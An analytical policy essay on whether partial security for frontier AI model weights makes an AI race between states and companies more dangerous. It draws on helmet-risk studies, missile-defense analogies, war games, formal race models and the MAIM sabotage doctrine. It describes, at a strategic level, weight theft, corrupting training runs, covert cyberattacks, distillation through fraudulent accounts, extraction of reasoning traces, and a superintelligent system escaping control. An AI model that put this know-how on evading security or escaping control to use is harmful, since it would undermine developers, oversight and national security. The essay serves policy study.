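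Helmet wearers averaged 40.4 pumps on the balloons that did not burst, and cap wearers averaged 31.1. The difference is 0.59 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen helmet wearer would outscore a randomly chosen cap wearer about 66 percent of the time. The helmet group also scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on a questionnaire about seeking thrills and new experiences. Anxiety did not differ between the groups, so the helmet did not seem to increase risk-taking by calming people down.

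This result is strange because a helmet can't protect anyone from a balloon on a screen, and nobody had told the participants that it was safety equipment. Gamble and Walker suggested that the helmet unconsciously made participants think of safety, and they connected this with social priming, a field in which several well-known findings have failed to replicate. Their sample was just large enough to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.63, slightly larger than the one they found, so this study alone doesn't settle much.

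The bolder players also played better, so the helmet seems to have made people less timid rather than reckless. Under these rules, expected winnings are highest for someone who stops at 64 pumps. Someone who plans to stop at 40 can expect to keep about 27.5 pumps' worth of money, compared with about 23.5 for someone who plans to stop at 31.

Studies of actual cycling give less support to risk compensation. Gamble and Walker discuss an experiment by Fyhri and Phillips in which people rode downhill with and without helmets. Regular helmet users rode more cautiously without one, but people who didn't normally wear a helmet took no more risk when they put one on. If AI developers behave like these cyclists, adding security might have little effect on how much risk they take, while discovering that the security had failed might make them much more careful.

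Other results are mixed. The literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one study in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed and another in which men rode faster with a helmet but women did not. It also cites a finding that people who say they always wear a helmet get into risky situations more often than non-wearers. Helmets may encourage risk, or people who ride in dangerous places may buy helmets. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, reports that researchers adjusted their estimate of helmets' benefit for possible risk compensation and got nearly the same figure. According to the review, the fall in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any change in behavior, though whether the behavioral effect is good or bad remains open.

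Protection can also change how other people behave toward the protected person. In 2007 Walker reported that drivers left him less room when he cycled with a helmet than without one. A later re-analysis of his data, *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, found that the helmet made no difference to how often cars passed within a meter. Walker's result was never strong evidence, because he was the only cyclist in the data. It would also have been a poor model for the rival's alarm, because a driver who leaves less room thinks the cyclist is safe, while an alarmed rival thinks that it is in danger itself.

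These findings give some support to the owner's temptation to take more risks, but the effect is unreliable and usually too small to cancel the benefit of protection. Findings about cyclists also may not carry over to a government or an AI company. A cyclist both wears the helmet and chooses the speed, but in a company the people who run security rarely decide when to release a model. That separation might weaken the temptation, since a research director may hardly think about the security team's work, or strengthen it, if the director sees only a reassuring summary. Drivers and cyclists also learn about their mistakes from near misses, whereas a laboratory may not discover a theft for years.

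### Missile shields and computer security

Political scientists could test the nuclear version of the argument directly. They could describe the same crisis with North Korea to all participants, tell different groups that American interceptors would stop none, half, 80 percent or nearly all of North Korea's missiles, and ask whether the United States should attack. They would need at least three groups to see whether support for an attack is highest with a partial shield.

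There seems to be no good experiment of this kind, and no war game that varies the quality of a missile shield and counts how often players escalate. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from a large body of survey research, which finds that Americans tend to support wars they expect to win with few American deaths. A shield that lowered the expected number of deaths would therefore probably raise support for using force, though it might not if people pay more attention to the missiles that get through than to the ones that are stopped. The president, not the public, makes these decisions, with advice from generals and intelligence officers, some of whom know how the shield has performed in tests.

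War games can provide this sort of evidence if enough people play them under controlled conditions. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, describes Tantalus, a game that combines cyber, nuclear and conventional operations. Its designers built it to produce a large set of data from human players. Players choose an action and then receive any deterrent threats from other players, which lets the designers study how well the threats work. The same approach would suit missile defense, with designers varying the shield's effectiveness from game to game.

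No well-established study shows that companies take more risk after they buy protection against hackers. To test this, researchers would have to measure three things in the same companies before and after the purchase: how secure managers think they are, how often hired testers can break in, and what the company does differently, such as storing more sensitive data or giving more employees access to it. A survey in which executives say they feel secure would not be enough, because they may be right. As in studies of helmets, researchers would also have to account for why each company bought protection, since it may be unusually careful or criminals may have already attacked it.

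### Games about an AI race

The most extensive record of simulated AI races comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. Usually four teams play technology companies and governments such as those of China and the United States, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The rules include secret research and cyber power, so teams can hide their work and steal each other's model weights.

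Runners-up in the games sometimes turned to force. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they attacked "in quite a few games". In Axios's account of such games, governments that see themselves falling behind "sometimes" use military action to stop the leader from deploying a system that would transform the world. Katzke and Futerman (2024) write in *The Manhattan Trap* that runners-up in one war game "regularly" end up fighting. These words suggest quite different frequencies, and none is a count. Even the most cautious of them means that players repeatedly thought of preventive action themselves and considered it worth the risk.

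The 43 games don't show whether weight security influenced the decision to attack. A team might attack because it can no longer steal the leader's model, because it tried to and failed, or because it never thought of theft. Testing for an effect would require games that differ only in how hard the leader's weights are to steal.

The leaders' behavior is just as hard to interpret. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report no team that delayed deployment for safety. The game's developers, quoted by Axios, also observed that companies talked about safety to governments while "often deprioritizing it internally". A false sense of security might cause this kind of risk-taking in development, but so might a close race, which gives teams a reason to hurry even if they feel completely exposed. If leaders neglect safety whether or not they trust their security, better security isn't the cause.

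The setting also makes an attack more attractive than it would be in reality. The players know that world-changing AI is possible and roughly how far each team has come, which real governments would have to guess. They also don't have to live with the consequences of what they start. Katzke and Futerman argue that if the first state to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) would gain a decisive military advantage, its rivals would have good reason to attack the project. They think a serious risk of war can be avoided only if the rivals don't understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rivals believe they can still win. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a similar result from a formal model, with mutual sabotage as the dominant outcome. A game that builds in the same assumptions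 will tend to produce the same conflicts, so its results don't independently confirm these arguments.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advise an American president on what unfolding events mean and how to respond. The scenario begins with an intelligence report that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Later, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support.

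The opening puts the Americans in the role of the alarmed rival, and their advice depended on how valuable they thought it was to be first. Participants who believed that AGI would give its owner a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. They also gave more serious thought to options that would help American AI but might destabilize relations with China. Others worried more about AI's danger to humanity and were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

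This fits the idea that a rival reacts to how long it expects the leader's advantage to last. Weight security can affect that expectation, since a lead that nobody can steal should last longer. But the connection is an inference, because the scenario was about a Chinese program and an American breakthrough, not about weight security. Participants did suggest giving AI companies access to sensitive and even classified data, which would make them more tempting targets for spies.

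No one played the Chinese side, so the exercise can't show whether the aggressive options would have provoked a response. Predd and colleagues also describe participants' tendencies without saying how many recommended each course of action. Rich Girven, writing for the RAND project on AGI, describes the goal of the exercises as preparedness, which means finding out what decisions and plans officials might need. Six discussions may be enough for that, but RAND didn't design them to forecast events.

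### How many games would be enough?

A proper test of weight security would take far more games than anyone has run. Suppose, for illustration, that followers attack in 30 percent of games when the leader's weights are easy to steal and in 50 percent when moderate security protects them. Researchers would need about 93 games of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. Intelligence Rising was run 43 times in four years, so at that pace the test would take about 17 years. Adding a third group with near-complete security would increase that to about 26 years.

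AI models can play such games much faster than people. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a tournament in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash acted as leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games and more than 300 turns. Both sides chose their moves at the same time, and the models wrote out their reasoning. The scenarios varied what was at stake, for example the loyalty of allies, the survival of a regime or the fear of a first strike. Researchers could give one side a leaky missile shield, or an AI laboratory with SL3 security, by changing a few lines of the instructions, and they could repeat the game hundreds of times.

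It would be hard to draw conclusions about people from such a result, because the models' training text probably includes a good deal of writing about deterrence and missile defense. If a model with a shield took more risks, or its opponent acted as if threatened, it might be behaving as a government would, or it might be repeating what strategists have written about governments in that position.

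## How partial weight security changes the incentives in an AI race

For now, the claim that better weight security could make an AI race more dangerous rests on reasoning about incentives, in five steps:

1. A follower that steals the leader's weights closes most of the gap between them.
2. As long as theft is likely, winning the race brings only a short lead and losing it costs little.
3. Better weight security makes the winner's lead last longer.
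4. Winning therefore becomes more valuable, and losing becomes more costly.
5. When more depends on the result, both sides race harder and accept greater risks to stop each other.

Nobody in this argument needs to want domination. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which fear of losing is enough. An American government on the verge of building superintelligence puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 percent. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it regards as equally disastrous. A government that cares above all about its own survival will go ahead. Now suppose that American spies could copy the Chinese system half the time. The 20 percent falls toward 10, and most of the reason for going ahead disappears. (It doesn't fall all the way, because a copy is no help if the Chinese system escapes control.)

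Formal models treat the prize similarly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes a "winner's advantage" from 0 to 1, where 1 means the winner takes everything. This advantage depends partly on spillovers from the winner's work, and a stolen copy of the weights would be a very large spillover. In a RAND model of the race to AGI, a country decides whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks.

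If every improvement in security makes a lead last longer, the stakes keep rising and are highest when theft is impossible. Moderate security would then be more dangerous than none but less dangerous than near-complete security. In the missile exchange models, by contrast, middling shields were the most dangerous because they would face only a retaliation weakened by a first strike. Weight theft has no obvious equivalent of that weakened retaliation.

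The argument needs another premise to show that moderate security is the most dangerous level. The premise could be that people misjudge moderate security more badly than very weak or very strong security. Or a rival might see the period of moderate security as its last chance to act before the leader shuts it out.

### Twelve months ahead, or two

Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead of its rival, and a theft of its weights would cut this to 2 months. (All the numbers in this example are only an illustration.) If the chance of theft is p, the expected lead in months is

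12(1 − p) + 2p = 12 − 10p.

The leader will be 12 months ahead if its weights are not stolen and 2 months ahead if they are. If the true chance of theft is 50 percent, the expected lead is 7 months, but if both sides believe the chance is only 10 percent, both expect 11. A leader who plans for an 11-month lead will either underestimate it by one month or overestimate it by nine.

The two sides need not make the same mistake.

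| Situation | Lead the leader expects | Lead the rival expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both correctly believe 50 percent | 7 months | 7 months |
| Both believe 10 percent | 11 months | 11 months |
| Only the leader believes 10 percent | 11 months | 7 months |
| Only the rival believes 10 percent | 7 months | 11 months |
| The leader believes 10 percent; the rival has secretly stolen the weights | 11 months | 2 months |
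| The leader believes 10 percent; the rival has tried, failed and given up | 11 months | 12 months |

If only the leader overestimates its security, it is tempted to press its rival harder than the facts justify, but the rival is no more alarmed than it should be. If only the rival makes this mistake, it is too alarmed, even though the leader has no such temptation. The leader could then try to reassure the rival by admitting that its security is poor, but that would invite theft, and the rival might not believe it.

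A rival that has already stolen the weights has the least reason to attack, because it knows that it is only two months behind. The leader, unaware of the theft, still believes that it is 11 months ahead. The rival can't correct this belief without revealing the theft, after which the leader would repair its security and perhaps speed up. If the leader then makes threats based on its supposed lead, the rival may refuse to yield, and each side will think the other is bluffing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks have already compromised it, and how two countries might go to war with both expecting to win. The paper adds that AI makes such mistakes easier because nobody can count it like planes or missiles.

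Near-complete security can still be the most alarming kind even if everyone overrates moderate security. Suppose the true chance of theft is 90 percent with little security, 50 percent with moderate security and 5 percent with near-complete security, and the true expected leads are 3, 7 and 11.5 months. If everyone overrates only moderate security and expects it to give an 11-month lead, that is still slightly less than the 11.5 months they expect from near-complete security.

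Moderate security can nevertheless be the worst overall, because it can cause nearly all of the alarm while preventing only half of the thefts. Suppose each month of lead that people expect adds one point of danger, and a certain theft adds ten. If beliefs are accurate, all three levels of security score 12. If people overrate moderate security, its score rises to 16 (11 for the expected lead and 5 for the risk of theft), while the others stay at 12.

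The result depends on how bad a theft is in itself. If a theft that is certain to happen counts for 20 points, little security and overrated moderate security both score 21, and near-complete security scores 12.5. If theft is any worse, moderate security is safer than little security even though everyone overrates it. So anyone who thinks partial protection is worse than none has to believe both that people greatly overrate it and that theft does fairly limited harm.

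The premise about timing holds even if no one makes a mistake. If the rival learns that the leader will soon move from moderate to near-complete security, it can expect its lag to grow from 7 months to 11.5, so waiting would put it another 4.5 months behind. The easiest response is to steal the weights immediately. Even this could be dangerous, since an intruder who can copy the weights may also be able to alter them, and the leader could easily mistake the theft for sabotage. A violent response would make sense only if the rival could tolerate being 7 months behind but not 11.5.

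### Does a long lead make a developer careful?

A developer that believes it has a long lead may also change how carefully it builds its systems. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes this question with a simple model. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

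A working system is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team builds a working system, the loser gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. To overtake a leader that chooses safety s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when

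s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't give the follower a reason to gamble on overtaking. A longer lead makes the race safer because it lets the leader choose a higher level. With an enmity of 0.9, a leader with a gap of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.67, but one with a gap of 0.2 chooses only 0.22.

The model doesn't include theft, but theft would plausibly affect both numbers. It narrows the gap, and the prospect of stealing the winner's system later makes defeat less bitter, which has the same effect as lower enmity. Weight security raises both, so the leader becomes more careful only if the gap grows proportionally more than the fear of losing. Some invented values show what can happen:

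| Situation | Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft is easy and will stay easy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 50 percent |
| Theft has been easy, but the final model will be secure | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 78 percent |
| Theft has always been hard | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 33 percent |

The middle row is the worst because earlier thefts have kept the follower close, but both teams expect the winner of the last round to keep its prize. This supports the claim that passing through the partial stage is dangerous, even though nobody in the example makes a mistake. The result depends on both teams expecting security to improve. If they expected it to stay moderate, they would fear losing less.

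In this model, a leader that doesn't know about a theft can lose the race but face a lower chance of disaster than if it had known. Suppose a theft has cut the gap from 0.6 to 0.2, with enmity at 0.9. The unaware leader chooses a safety level of 0.67. If the follower can see that level, it overtakes with a safety level just under 0.47, and the chance of disaster is about 53 percent. Had the leader known about the theft, it would have dropped its safety level to 0.22, and the chance of disaster would have been 78 percent.

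False confidence in weight security can lead a company to take fewer risks in development, which is the opposite of the temptation that missile defense creates for its owner. But it can also lead a government to take more risks toward a rival, because a government that thinks it is a year ahead may make threats that it would not make with a two-month lead. A company might test its models patiently while the government behind it uses the supposed lead to coerce another country.

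Leaders may not use their leads to improve safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can increase safety up to a point without reducing its chances of winning. But in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, governments can only pause completely or race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the outcome of the race is certain in that model, the frontrunner may be more inclined to race because it knows it will win. In the Intelligence Rising games, too, no team delayed deployment for safety.

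The follower may also become more reckless as it falls further behind. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a moderately hostile follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, so protecting the weights prevents the danger that theft would create. But when enmity is high, a larger gap increases the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also suggests that falling behind increases risk. A long, secure lead could therefore make the leader more careful while making a bitter rival less careful.

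This matters only if a follower that loses the race can still cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that it can't. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and found that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's effect on safety grows relative to the winner's. A desperate follower could probably do great harm with only the second-best AI system.

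### What each side can see

Someone who steals a model's weights gains its capabilities and, by running it, also learns how good it is and so how far ahead its developer has got. Strong security keeps thieves from learning this, and whether that is good for safety depends on the race.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information can increase the danger. Their formulas, applied to two teams whose capabilities can differ by at most as much as their safety levels can, give these chances of disaster:

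| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 50 percent | 0 |
| Only their own capability | 67 percent | 56 percent |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67 percent | 42 percent |

The race is safest in both columns when teams don't know their capabilities, but no developer can stay ignorant of its own models for long. The last two rows are therefore the relevant comparison for weight security. In this table, being able to see a rival's capability makes the race safer at the lower level of enmity but makes no difference at the higher level.

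Emery-Xu and colleagues extended the model by letting the weaker side win through luck and adding a measure of how decisive a small lead is. If one side's performance is 0.2 higher, it wins about 60 percent of the time when decisiveness is 2, and about 98 percent of the time when decisiveness is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close together and cut safety drastically. The reduction in competition is the stronger effect except in very decisive races, so openness usually helps.

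Weight security probably makes a race more secret. It probably also makes the race more decisive, because it makes theft harder, and theft is one way for a less capable side to avoid defeat. Greater decisiveness increases the danger. Secrecy also increases it in most races, but reduces it in the most decisive ones. So the model doesn't support a general rule that developers should hide their progress, or that they should reveal it.

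Ignorance is harmful when it makes a state overestimate its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that American uncertainty about Germany's progress helped drive the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. In an AI race, a follower that can no longer see inside the leader's systems may think they are far better than they are.

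Secrecy can also hide restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms that share the risk of a common disaster. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms can't properly observe whether the others have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition in which each continues, hoping the others will quit first.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

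Some writers want rivals to keep the ability both to watch the leader and to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power will let another gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because a rival's project threatens everyone else's survival whether it succeeds or its builders lose control of it. States will therefore sabotage any project that looks likely to reach either point. Because each state expects this, none should dare to try for a monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and they think it already exists.

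They arrange the possible forms of sabotage as a ladder of increasing severity. It starts with spying on a developer's staff and messages, followed by covert attacks such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Next come overt cyberattacks on datacenters and power plants, then physical attacks on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities. Stealing the weights is on the covert rung, along with secretly ruining a training run.

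Hendrycks and colleagues also compare fortifying datacenters to missile defense. The United States and the Soviet Union preserved their mutual vulnerability with the 1972 treaty, and Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings against fortifying datacenters. They also consider fortification impractical. Burying a datacenter would multiply the construction time by three to five and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get at it. But rumors of a fortified datacenter might be enough to frighten a rival.

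Their advice on weights follows the same reasoning. They want developers to protect weights against well-funded terrorist groups and against employees who would leak them for ideological reasons, which is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. They think trying to keep out the strongest states would fail and would make an attack on the project more likely. The attempt would also take years and drive away foreign researchers, when Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. They also worry more about public release of the weights, which nobody could reverse, than about theft by a superpower.

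Hendrycks and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from the missile defense argument that imperfect defenses are destabilizing. They consider moderate security for model weights safer than either extreme, because it keeps the weights from terrorists without shutting out other great powers, as near-complete security would.

The race models give a reason to doubt Hendrycks and colleagues' case for leaving weights within a superpower's reach. A rival that can steal each new model stays close behind, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a small gap makes the leader careless. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that the threat of sabotage stops the race before it reaches the dangerous stage. Their case therefore depends on their argument that sabotage deters.

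### Security measures that also stop saboteurs

Weight security that only prevented copying would leave MAIM mostly intact, because a rival that couldn't catch up could still interfere. Many measures do more than prevent copying, and the following table gives a rough judgment of what each one does.

| Measure | Prevents theft | Prevents sabotage | Hides progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting how much data can leave the datacenter | Yes | Hardly | Hardly |
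| Giving fewer employees access to the weights | Yes | Yes, by insiders | Somewhat |
| Disconnecting the systems from the internet | Yes | Yes, by hackers | Somewhat |
| Keeping research results and discussions secret | Somewhat | Somewhat | Yes |
| Burying the datacenter | Hardly | Yes, by missiles | Hardly |

Weight security most resembles a missile shield when it keeps out hackers and disloyal employees whether they intend theft or sabotage, because a rival then loses both a way to catch up and a way to stop the leader. A limit on outgoing data mainly protects against theft. It can make copying a very large file slow and conspicuous, but someone who wants to ruin a training run doesn't need to take any data out.

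A developer that wanted to avoid alarming a rival could start with measures of that kind. These would be like Glaser and Fetter's boost-phase interceptors, which physically couldn't reach most Russian missiles. But a developer would be foolish to deliberately leave itself open to sabotage, because disgruntled employees and criminals can damage a training run too, and corrupted weights might behave dangerously without anyone noticing.

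Even excellent protection for the computers leaves the buildings, cooling systems and power supply exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert cyberattacks partly because these cause little diplomatic trouble, but they don't fully address what happens if better security blocks them. A rival determined to stop the project would then have only overt attacks on these facilities left, which are more likely to start a war. It might decide that such attacks are too dangerous and give up, or it might carry them out.

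### When would a rival attack?

MAIM's critics object mainly to making threats of attack the foundation of stability. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes this as a world in which great powers threaten preventive war to enforce controls on AI, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Karl Mueller, one of three RAND analysts who evaluated MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), later developed an alternative with Frelinger in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever military capabilities its adversaries develop, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

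One weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a nuclear power retaliates after an attack everyone can see, whereas a state under MAIM has to strike before a rival's project succeeds. It must therefore judge whether a training run is a bid for dominance or just next year's product. Waiting for proof may leave it too late to act, but acting on suspicion may mean attacking a project that was no threat. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to make this judgment easier, including AI systems that could check a rival's code on site and report only whether it breaks the rules. Until such inspections exist, states have to rely on spies, and weight security makes spying harder.

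How much harder is unclear. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, assumes that China will watch American projects closely and that American security probably won't be good enough to prevent it. Chinese beliefs about a project should then stay fairly accurate. On that view, mistakes about the lead are more likely on the American side, where a developer may not know who is reading its files. The paper notes a possible exception, which is that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence.

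The most direct work on when a rival would attack is RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that push states toward preventive action and apply them to AGI. According to Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, they find that an attack is most likely if leaders expect that the first country to reach AGI will quickly gain a decisive and lasting advantage.

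Weight security mainly affects how long the leader's advantage lasts. In the example with the 12-month lead, good security keeps the follower a year behind instead of two months, but it doesn't change what the leader can do with a year. If AGI spreads slowly through the economy and changes the military balance gradually, a secure 12-month lead is probably not worth a war. If AGI would let the leader disable another country's nuclear forces within weeks, even a two-month lead might be intolerable, and leaving the weights easy to steal would not reassure anyone. Weight security makes the most difference between these extremes, when the leader needs several months to turn its lead into power.

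According to RAND's summary of the work, uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or near the danger is. This weakens any simple claim that partial security is worst because nobody knows how well it works. A government unsure whether a rival's security has shut it out may attack to be safe, or it may wait and try to steal the next model. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), specialists debate the related question of whether the greater danger comes from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself.

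The United States faced a similar decision in the early 1960s, when, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. It didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. One case proves little, but fear of a rival's new weapon was clearly not enough by itself to prompt an attack. Datacenters are no longer unlikely targets. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. That is different from attacking to stop an AI project, but it shows that datacenters are within reach.

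### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman think that a country racing for superintelligence faces a bad outcome whether or not its weight security holds. If espionage works, its rivals keep pace without spending much, and the country gains nothing from the race. If espionage fails, the rivals may resort to force. Some people have proposed an AI version of the Manhattan Project, but the original project leaked important secrets to the Soviet Union.

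Moderate security doesn't clearly worsen the incentives in an AI race. If spies succeed half the time, the race is less pointless than with no security, and the rival is less desperate than with perfect security. A rival with a reasonable chance of stealing the next model might prefer to keep trying to steal it, as long as it doesn't overrate the leader's defenses or expect them to improve soon.

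Katzke and Futerman also warn that extreme security would probably concentrate a project in one place, where a single military attack could destroy it. Rivals who can't easily steal from a project but can easily bomb it have a reason to strike first, much as they would against a missile with several warheads in a vulnerable silo. An SL5 laboratory would have to spread its work over several secure sites to avoid this, which makes SL5 harder to achieve.

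They still think cooperation is possible, because they see the race as a trust dilemma. Each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. In their illustration, both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability q, its expected payoff is 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing. Cooperation takes little trust in this example, since holding back is better whenever q is above one in nine, or about 11 percent.

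Weight security could change these payoffs by increasing the reward for racing alone. If a government believes its lead is safe and values racing alone at 9 instead of 2, it will hold back only if it is at least 50 percent confident that the other side will too. If it values racing alone at 12, it will race even if it is certain that the other side will hold back. The situation is then a prisoner's dilemma, which is how supporters of racing see it, according to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). A government that wrongly believes its lead is safe will make the same choice, so overrated security can destroy an agreement even though the actual gain from racing alone is much smaller than it looks.

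Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the prize is so large, since the first country to build AGI may not be able to dominate the others. Katzke and Futerman give a country that races alone only 2 points, partly because a superintelligent system could escape control or a small group could use it to seize power at home. No level of weight security removes these risks.

An agreement to hold back would also need a way to check that both sides were complying. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control often fails because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. Poor weight security makes this problem worse, because an inspector could steal the weights. A developer that can show inspectors what its chips are doing while keeping them away from the weights risks less by letting them in.

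## How well frontier weights are protected, and how developers judge their lead

The race examples used invented numbers for the chance of theft and the length of the lead. Real developers must estimate both, and outsiders mostly have to rely on what developers publish.

### Where developers stand on RAND's scale

No leading developer seems to have published an independent assessment of where its security falls on RAND's scale. The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections called ASL-3, mainly because its models might soon help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. The company narrowed the security part of ASL-3 that same month, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic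 had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers ASL-3 was meant to stop, and it expanded that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and any staff member working for a foreign state.

An SL3 system should stop insiders, and intelligence services commonly recruit employees. On paper, then, ASL-3 fell a little short of SL3 and well short of SL4. Anthropic's actual protection may have been better or worse than its written standard.

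Anthropic explained that people seeking help with a weapon would be more likely to trick a public model than to steal one, and that few employees were capable of theft. That argument is reasonable for terrorists but doesn't apply to a rival government that wants to catch up. Security that is adequate for the danger a developer has in mind can therefore be too weak to protect its lead.

Anthropic's policy includes SL4 only as a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic thinks developers will need roughly that level once their models can automate AI research, but says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It did promise "moonshot" research into ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers, and announced in April 2026 that these projects had started. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of early 2025 also recommended levels between SL2 and SL4, depending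 on what a model can do. Outsiders can't infer from these recommendations what level a company has reached.

Anthropic went further in November 2026. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed pre-training, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. It set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began replacing outside software with its own. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, which chief executive Dario Amodei said was typical of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry.

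That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the flaws could have let an attacker reach the weights. Fixing them helps, but anyone who judged the company's security before it found them had incomplete information.

Outsiders have publicly checked very little of this. Anthropic promises a third-party review about once a year, but that review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked. Amodei has also promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and he says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that this work has begun. These evaluators can confirm that a restricted cluster exists and that staff follow the rules, but someone would have to attempt a break-in to find out whether a foreign intelligence service could get in.

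There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights, but less closely guarded models have leaked. In 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared online soon after the company gave them to researchers, and in early 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model. The public learned of both leaks because the leakers posted the files, which a spy would not do. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the November delay. He can only speak for what Anthropic has detected, and RAND found that the most capable intruders often go unnoticed for years.

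### What a rival can get without the weights

A rival that can't copy a model's weights may still be able to imitate the model through distillation, which means sending it many questions, collecting the answers and training another model to give similar ones. Companies legitimately distill their own models to make smaller versions. Distilling someone else's model requires only customer accounts, so weight security can't prevent it.

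According to Tokenfeed, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter restrictions on them. The accounts may have been hard to spot individually, because they averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, and an ordinary heavy user could exceed that. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that in September 2025 the company had barred customers anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based in China or other restricted regions. Anthropic can enforce this ban only if it knows who its customers are.

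The security firm Xint found another weakness, according to *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026). A flaw at OpenAI let Xint move reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes while working out an answer, from one model to another. This required no access to the weights and could make distillation cheaper.

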